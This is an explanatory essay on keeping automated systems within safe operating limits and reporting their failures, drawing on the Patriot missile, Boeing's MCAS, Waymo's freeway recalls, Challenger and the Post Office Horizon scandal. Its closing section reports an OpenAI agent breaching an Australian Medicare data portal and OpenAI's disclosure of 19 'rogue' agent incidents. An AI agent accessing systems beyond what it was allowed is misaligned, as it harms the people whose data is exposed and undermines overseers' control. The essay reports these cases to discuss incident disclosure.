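On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was supposed to protect the area, but it failed to track the missile and never fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, explained why in a February 1992 report.

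The Army had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and shoot down Soviet aircraft, running for only a few hours at each site. At Dhahran the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar spotted a target, predicted where the target would be next, and then looked only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and converted to seconds by multiplying by 1/10.

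In binary, 1/10 never ends:

0.0001100110011001100110011…

The computer stored numbers in 24 bits and kept 23 places after the point. The part it cut off was

2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁸ + 2⁻²⁹ + … ≈ 0.0000000954.

Each tick of the clock was therefore short by about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

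A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO gave these figures:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the Mach 5 that GAO gives elsewhere for the Scud, the last shift would be nearer 575 metres, but the radar would have looked in the wrong place either way. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that the software subtracts one time from another, so an error in both would have mostly cancelled. But programmers adapting the Patriot to faster targets had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the program.

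On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of operation. The shift grows in proportion to time, so after about 20 hours it would reach 50 percent and the system would lose its target. Army officials assumed that nobody ran the system that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

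Restarting the computer took about a minute and reset the clock. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the error small enough for the radar to search for the incoming missile in the right place, and a crew would have needed only a wristwatch to follow the instruction. The soldiers might still have died, since a second GAO report that year found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of Patriot engagements.

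### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Users operated the Patriot beyond its intended limits in the field, but designers can also take a system beyond its original design before anyone buys it. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

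The original MCAS was for rare, steep turns at high speed. It acted only if the angle of the wing to the oncoming air and the force of the turn were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the force condition, because a slow aircraft near a stall does not produce much force. After these changes, a single sensor on the side of the nose, which measured the angle of the air, could trigger MCAS, and MCAS could move the stabiliser more than four times as far as before. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

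Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it would add to the crew's work but they could cope. Failures in this class do not need the redundancy required for those that could destroy the aircraft. The rating assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. That test used the original, weaker version of the system.

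Boeing kept the rating when it extended MCAS. An international panel convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found in 2019 that the company had not updated its certification documents to match the change. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's simulator trials had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the failed sensor. The pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and contradictory warnings that a failed sensor also causes.

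On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Another false sensor reading preceded the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people.

Each change to MCAS had an engineering reason. The error was to treat the changed system as the one Boeing had already assessed. An operating range has to include what a system is allowed to do and what information it relies on, as well as where people use it.

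### Waymo's freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025. The industry had long expected freeways to be easier than city streets because they have no jaywalkers and no turns across oncoming traffic, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

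*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars entering construction zones. One car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo found that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

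The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. A recall of this kind is a formal admission of a safety defect, usually fixed with a software update. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, filed the recall for 3,871 vehicles on 17 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Passenger rides on freeways resumed gradually from late July, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

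The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

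On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones with workers present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). By 17 November, when the order became public, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It filed a second recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers, writing on 30 November, put the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

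People outside Waymo can't tell how much the June remedy helped without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it. The company reported 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. These counts are similar, but if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than the counts suggest.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, thinks Waymo should have stopped to investigate after the first event. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, he counts three problems for which Waymo announced a quick fix, kept operating, and then had more incidents. The other two were flooded roads and stopped school buses. He concludes that temporary restrictions are hard to make work because a company has to track real-world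 hazards as they appear.

The flood recall shows both the value and the difficulty of such restrictions. On 20 April an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed the system's approved scope of operation the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy covered all 3,791 vehicles more than two weeks before Waymo filed the recall on 6 May. NHTSA acknowledged the interim remedy but still required Waymo to describe a final one.

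The method is fast because Waymo could narrow the range before it fully understood the fault. But someone has to predict where the floods will be, and according to Koopman, the prediction was not good enough.

### Writing limits that people can enforce

An organisation should write its operating range as conditions that someone can check before the system acts. "Straightforward household claims" is useless for this, because a claim often turns out not to be straightforward only after the system has got it wrong. The insurance office might write:

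| Condition | Limit | How the office checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Under £5,000 | Add up all claims from the same incident |
| Language | English | Run a language check on every document |
| Policies | One | Search by address as well as by name |
| Authority | Pay or refuse, but not cancel a policy | Block other actions in the software |
| Volume | Up to 600 claims a day | Count arrivals |
| Version | The version that staff tested | Compare with the release log |

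The limit on volume matters because a storm can bring in a month's claims in two days, and they will not resemble the claims in an ordinary month. Conditions that everyone takes for granted belong in the table too. For example, a self-driving car may rely on working traffic lights, which failed during a blackout in San Francisco.

Some limits are impossible to enforce because checking them requires the ability that the system lacks. A car that cannot reliably recognise a construction zone cannot reliably obey a rule to stay out of one. The organisation then has to choose a wider limit that the system can recognise, such as keeping the car off the freeway altogether. Similarly, the office's software may not detect that a customer has died, but it can hand back any claim whose sender is not the policyholder.

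The check should run separately from the system that makes the decision, and claims outside the range should go to a person however high the system's confidence score. Staff should record every exception and also look at cases just inside the limit. If the number of claims between £4,900 and £5,000 suddenly doubles, customers may have learned where the limit is, or a handler may be entering £4,999 to clear a backlog.

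Extending the system's range requires evidence from the new cases. If the office wants to raise its limit from £5,000 to £8,000, it can first run the system *in shadow* on claims between those amounts, with a person making every decision and the system's answers recorded only for comparison. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 800 takes 2,400 such claims without a mistake, or a year's worth for an office that receives 200 a month. Managers will find this slow, and a reasonable compromise is to let the system pay the larger claims while a person checks every refusal.

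An extension can make each mistake worse, so counting mistakes is not enough. Wrongly refusing a £7,500 claim may leave a family without a usable bathroom for months. The office should redo its hazard assessment whenever it changes the conditions the system works in, the system's authority or the information it uses. Boeing changed all three at once for MCAS.

The office should also decide in advance what will make it withdraw the system. After a failure, people can easily dismiss it as a special case, and normalisation of deviance makes each repetition easier to accept. A *withdrawal trigger* specifies the event, how many times it may happen, which part of the range to close and how quickly.

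For serious failures the number should be one. For lesser failures it has to allow for chance. Suppose the office accepts an average of one wrong refusal a month in some category, and that refusals occur independently. The chance of k in a month is then

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The chance of three or more is about 8 percent, so a trigger set at three would close the category by mistake roughly once a year. The chance of four or more is 1.9 percent, or about once in four years. Four is probably the better choice if withdrawal is expensive, and three if the refusals do real damage. Setting either trigger in advance is better than arguing about whether to close the category in the month when the problem arises.

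Waymo's June filings mention no trigger fixed in advance. If the company had had a rule to put a safety driver back in every freeway car after one entry into an active construction zone, the rule would have applied from 11 April, before the other 23 entries that Waymo reported. Such a rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and the company may have had internal thresholds. But after the June recall, another such entry was an obvious event to plan for.

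The trigger should also include the conditions for the system's return. Waymo eased its April restrictions after changes aimed partly at planned closures, and in May its cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones in the next lane. Before a system returns, the office should require an explanation that covers all the known failures, followed by a clean run in shadow on the cases that caused them, rather than accept a new software version alone.

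Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system. In the insurance office this could be the head of compliance, or anyone else whose pay and promotion do not depend on how many claims the system closes. That person needs the technical means to send claims back to staff without asking the product team. They also need a deputy for weekends and a rehearsal at least once a year. The product's managers can argue for reopening afterwards. Waymo's own committee acted within a day of the May incidents, so internal bodies can be quick. But in November California's regulator, which does not depend on fares for revenue, ordered its restriction before Waymo had announced a national pause.

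### When narrowing the range costs lives

Withdrawing an automated system will hurt someone if the system is safer than the people who would replace it. This is a serious objection to withdrawal, and Waymo has unusually good figures to support it.

Waymo compares its driverless cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven about 271 million miles and had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, which is 55 fewer. Sataua reports the company's figure of 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury, and Waymo (2026) puts the number prevented at 841.

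If the 55 crashes avoided are 95 percent of the expected number, average drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 for that distance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Even an 85 percent reduction would be a large improvement.

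However, the comparison is a poor guide to freeways. In an earlier version of the same data, Waymo said its human benchmarks were for surface streets. The construction-zone entries caused no crashes, so they would not count against the company however often they happened. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, points out that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions of the system. The figures also come from Waymo, although it publishes its data and methods.

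If these figures are taken at face value, Waymo prevents about one serious crash for every five million miles it drives. A withdrawal that moves five million miles of driving to average human drivers would therefore lead to about one more serious crash. On freeways the increase per mile is probably smaller, because human drivers crash less often there.

An organisation can withdraw an automated system from the conditions in which it fails and keep it everywhere else. Suppose human drivers cause one unit of harm per million miles, while an automated car causes 0.1 units in ordinary conditions but 3 in construction zones, which make up 1 percent of the miles.

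| Who drives | Harm per million miles |
|---|---|
| People drive everywhere | 1.00 |
| The system drives everywhere | 0.129 |
| People drive in construction zones only | 0.109 |
| People drive 3 percent of miles, including all construction zones | 0.127 |
| People drive 10 percent of miles, including all construction zones | 0.19 |

Although the system is much safer than people on average, taking it out of construction zones makes everyone safer, as long as the restriction covers no more than about 3.2 percent of the miles. With these numbers, a company that had to close a tenth of its network to keep its cars out of construction zones would do more harm than good.

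California's restriction is narrower than a ban on the service, since Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Whether it is narrow enough is uncertain, and depends on how much of Waymo's driving was on freeways, how human drivers compare on those freeways, and how likely a car in a closed lane is to hit someone. The last is the hardest to estimate, because 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision are compatible with a true risk as high as one in eight per entry.

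Averages also don't show who bears the risk. A road worker gains little from a passenger's safer journey and has not agreed to share a closed lane with a fast-moving car. This is a good reason to require more than a good overall safety record. Waymo can still gather evidence under the restriction, because it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars.

The restriction does more harm the longer it lasts, so the regulator should say what evidence would end it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timeline. The regulator could define "reliably" as a maximum failure rate. To show that a car fails to avoid a closure less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need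 about 3,000 encounters with varied closures without a failure. It could stage many of these on a test track or have a specialist at the wheel when the car encounters them.

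## Changing the incentives that make rare failures invisible

A withdrawal trigger works only if somebody reports the failure that should set it off, and people often have reasons not to. Preventing a failure earns no credit. People mistake a lucky escape for competence, even when it was their own. Disclosing a failure usually harms the person who does it and benefits others. The evidence suggests that these are three separate problems with different remedies, although managers may see them all as a matter of honesty.

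### Prevention earns no credit

Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why improvement programmes that work well in a few firms fail in most.

In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on hours worked and on capability, which is the output per hour. Capability declines as machines age and procedures go out of date. Time spent on improvement can restore it, but the results take months in a simple process and years in a complex one. A manager who is missing a target can therefore raise output this week only by making people work harder. Once workers have no spare hours left, they find more by skipping maintenance, training and the investigation of faults. Output rises until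 capability starts to fall, and then the manager presses harder, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this loop the *capability trap*. It can also run the other way, if an organisation spends the time it saves on further improvement.

Suppose the insurance office's four remaining handlers work a combined 160 hours a week and each settle one handed-back claim an hour. They spend 16 of those hours tracing the causes of wrong decisions, which is just enough to keep their productivity steady, so they settle 144 claims a week. When a backlog builds up, they stop tracing causes and output rises to 160. If recurring faults then reduce their productivity by 2 percent a month, they settle 142 claims a week after six months, fewer than before the change, and 126 after a year.

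A manager who raises output by applying pressure will probably draw the wrong lesson from the first few weeks. In the paper's example, the manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person and gets them. Two come from shorter breaks and four from improvement work that people quietly stop doing. The manager concludes that staff had been slacking for all six, and so overestimates the effect of pressure threefold. Firms also tend to promote people who rescue late projects, and those people favour others like themselves. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping that a colleague's would come out first.

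The best evidence for the remedy comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant, than the industry's leaders, but its equipment was running less of the time. A team turned the model into a role-playing game in which players who took machines out of service for planned maintenance saw costs rise before they fell. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 percent with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20 percent. At 23 comparable plants, the time between failures rose by 5 percent and costs rose by 7 percent. Plants were not assigned to the programme at random, so keener managers may account for part of the difference.

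BP's refinery at Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but managers persisted because the game had prepared them for this. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the wasteful burning of butane. They now did it in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

Managers can notice neglect more easily with pumps than with claims systems, however, because a neglected pump eventually breaks and stops production. A neglected claims system can keep closing claims at full speed while wrongly refusing more of them, so an office could stay in the trap for years without any fall in output.

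### Luck looks like skill

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. Short of time, the manager had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who lost the spacecraft, although all three had made the same decisions.

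They also ran experiments on whether near misses affect what people do next. Participants drove a simulated rover on Mars and decided whether to continue through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Some knew that the rover had come through earlier storms. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

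Some of this could be sensible, since surviving a storm is evidence about how dangerous storms are. If the 40 percent figure came from four failures in ten crossings, three more safe crossings would lower it to four in thirteen, or 31 percent. But that is a modest change, and Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

Later work by the same group extended the result to hurricanes. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, like members of the public, chose less insurance if they had been through a near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) attributed the effect to optimism, because people's general willingness to take risks did not change. Most usefully, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate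 Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

Most of these experiments used hypothetical scenarios and came from a few researchers who often work together. Evidence from real evacuations is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, and Hurricane Fran, which threatened the state later that year. The study found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha had made people ignore the warnings about Fran.

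The evidence is firmer for a closely related bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment, using 692 participants instead of the original 20. Each participant read about a man with a heart condition who had an operation that kills 8 percent of patients, then rated the decision to go ahead. Ratings were higher when the operation succeeded, by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in another. Among people who said the outcome should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

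Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) summarises their finding that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. This is a problem for tail cases, because many of them fit no category until after they have done harm.

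Luck matters most where failures are rare, because people who learn from their own experience may never see one. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and 64 percent of people who read a description of the odds chose it, compared with 28 percent of those who learned the odds by sampling outcomes. The sampling group typically sampled each option about seven times, and the chance of seeing no loss in seven tries of the risky option is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. A later meta-analysis confirmed the difference and attributed much of it to small samples.

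Telling people the true frequency of a rare failure can make them less concerned about it. *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* cites research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that insured homeowners lowered their estimates of the risk as information about the location and rate of earthquakes spread. A monthly report of "three wrong refusals in 3,000" may similarly reassure a manager. A better report would also describe one of the three, including the sum involved and what happened to the customer. For a near miss, it should state exactly what stopped the harm. If a handler caught an error because she had once lived in that street, reporting only that "a handler caught the error" would wrongly suggest that a safeguard had worked.

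### Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known that gas could damage the rings since the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. The design allowed for no erosion, but tests showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, so NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, decided they had a safety margin and kept flying.

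Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a sequence that NASA repeated for years. Engineers found damage, formally acknowledged that the risk had risen, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and launched. Each decision took the previous one as its starting point, so damage that would have stopped the programme in 1981 was considered within experience by 1985. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following the rules. The normalisation of deviance was dangerous because they did not think they were gambling. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) records a second part of her argument, that the layers of a large organisation keep people from learning what others know. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy".

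Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to calling the remaining rubber a safety margin. The rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. Feynman added that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next.

Critics dispute how much normalisation explains. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the senior Thiokol manager at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. His memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), puts much more of the blame on particular managers and on pressure to launch. Others blame poor statistical analysis. The charts used that evening compared temperature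 with damage only for flights that had damage. When the commission included all the flights, it found damage on all four launches below 66°F and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues calculated in 1989 that at 31°F the joints had at least a 13 percent chance of failing catastrophically.

Vaughan's account is convincing for the years from 1981 to 1985 but weaker for the night before the launch, when the engineers who knew the seals best had stopped accepting the damage and said so. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found the same pattern, but its finding is not fully independent, because *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter. Almost any organisation that has had an accident will turn out to have tolerated some deviation beforehand, so to test the idea properly,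 researchers would have to count how often organisations tolerate deviations without harm.

The practical remedy for an office is to keep comparing current performance with the original standard. If the claims system made one wrong refusal in 2,000 when staff tested it and now makes one in 900, the monthly report should compare the current rate with the test rate as well as with last month's.

### What disclosure would have cost the Post Office

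In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the company now called Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to cover any shortfall the system showed. The Post Office could bring its own criminal prosecutions, and it used Horizon's figures as evidence.

In 2010 the Post Office was moving branches to Horizon Online, a new version of its Horizon system. If a branch had a discrepancy at the end of an accounting period and the operator followed a particular series of steps, the discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but stayed in the central accounts, so the branch wrongly appeared to balance. According to notes from a meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff that autumn, since published by the public inquiry, this affected about 40 branches and the total loss was about £20,000. The Post Office had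 nearly 12,000 branches, so roughly one in 300 was affected.

The notes list what might happen if the fault became widely known. It could cause a loss of confidence in Horizon, affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data, and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The group also discussed having Fujitsu alter the branches' figures directly, and noted that this might lead to questions about tampering.

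The notes reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers on 8 October 2010. Three days later, Seema Misra, who had run a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial for stealing £74,000. Her branch had used the older version of Horizon, so this fault could not have caused the shortfall. But her defence was that Horizon could produce false shortfalls, and the prosecution did not disclose the notes. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues hoping the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

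Disclosure did not become easier with time. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had known of faults in Horizon and had not told the courts. The Post Office set up a weekly call for staff to share what they knew about problems with the system. Within weeks Clarke heard that someone had given an instruction to shred the minutes of the calls, and he wrote a second advice.

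The High Court ruled in 2019 that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021. The inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. This volume covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and the rest of the report will address who knew what. The inquiry found that about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom had been convicted on Horizon evidence, and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Compensation has cost the government well over £1 billion.

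Correcting 40 accounts would have cost little. Admitting that the system could be wrong was harder, because hundreds of earlier decisions depended on its being right. That admission gets harder every year a system stays in use. An insurer that finds a cause of wrongful refusals in the first month has to reopen a few claims. After five years it has to reopen thousands, and some of the managers who would decide whether to do so will have built careers on the system. An organisation should therefore decide before launch who must hear about a fault and within how many days, and let somebody who was not responsible for the earlier cases decide whether to reopen them.

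### A reporting system that people use

Employees face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses. Half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system, and only a third could correctly identify one. Fear affects reporting most for the events people could learn the most from. Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that in radiation oncology, the closer a near miss came to harming someone, the more people's willingness to report it depended on feeling safe to speak up.

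American aviation has the best-known solution to this problem. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the agency could also take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

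Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of what went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). At least two analysts, usually retired pilots or controllers, read each account and may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and removes identifying details before adding the report to its public database. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

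The date stamp is valuable because the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend the licence for a violation that the pilot reported within ten days. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it in some other way. The protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents on to the authorities with the names attached.

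Reporters also see results. NASA sends alerts about hazards to airports, manufacturers and the FAA, and publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, based on extracts from the reports. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

An insurance office can copy most of this. The person who receives reports should have no say in the reporter's pay or discipline, and should not work for the team that runs the claims system. Protection should cover honest mistakes that staff report promptly, including mistakes in using or checking the system, but not fraud or deliberate concealment. Everyone who files a report should hear within a set time what happened as a result.

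Two features do not transfer easily. NASA can remove everything that would identify a flight, but an office that learns it wrongly refused a widow's claim has to find the claim and pay it, so it can keep the handler confidential but not the case. Removing the handler's name also gives little protection in a team of four, where everybody knows who deals with small businesses. Small organisations would do better to share a receiver for reports, perhaps run by a trade association. This would also let one insurer learn from another's near miss.

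Leadership seems to matter as well as procedure. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Madsen's finding that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects.

### Why more reports can be good news

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the law to more than 900 in the year after, mostly because controllers reported mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

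The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If an office's near misses fall from 500 to 400 while the share reported rises from 10 to 30 percent, reports go up from 50 to 120.

In the 1990s, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital wards. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded rates, probably because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. Few studies could directly separate how often nurses make errors from how often they report them, because that requires an error count that does not rely on their reports.

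An office can get such a count from its random audit. If auditors find 20 wrong refusals and staff had already reported five of them, the *reporting share* is 25 percent. When reports rise, people are probably becoming more open if the reporting share rises too, and failures are probably increasing if it stays the same. With only 20 failures the estimate is rough, so the office should combine several audits before drawing conclusions.

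Even a complete count of events is not a rate. The Claims Journal article gives a month of surveillance data from four airports, showing how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 10,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 0.83 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 0.54 |
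| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 0.93 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 3.04 |

Atlanta had the most close calls and Memphis the fewest, but Memphis had by far the highest rate per interaction. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on five events, so Memphis deserves a closer look before anyone blames its controllers. The article says that near collisions were 31 percent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but by these counts they were 11 percent less frequent per interaction.

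### Reporting AI incidents

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from this count without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, how hard OpenAI looked for failures, and what it left out. The count also cannot show that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of a company that has published nothing. If customers and politicians treat it as evidence that they are, other companies will learn to publish less.

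A more basic weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses when to disclose. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Data breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify. When an outside company's agent gets in, that organisation may not know about the breach, and the company that does know has an incentive to finish its own investigation before disclosing it.

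Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. But EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet. Even then, it will not cover the insurance office's claims for burst pipes, because the Act's high-risk list includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not the handling of household claims.

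Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Medicare portal had been in Europe, the code would probably have required a report in June or early July. In California, a law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

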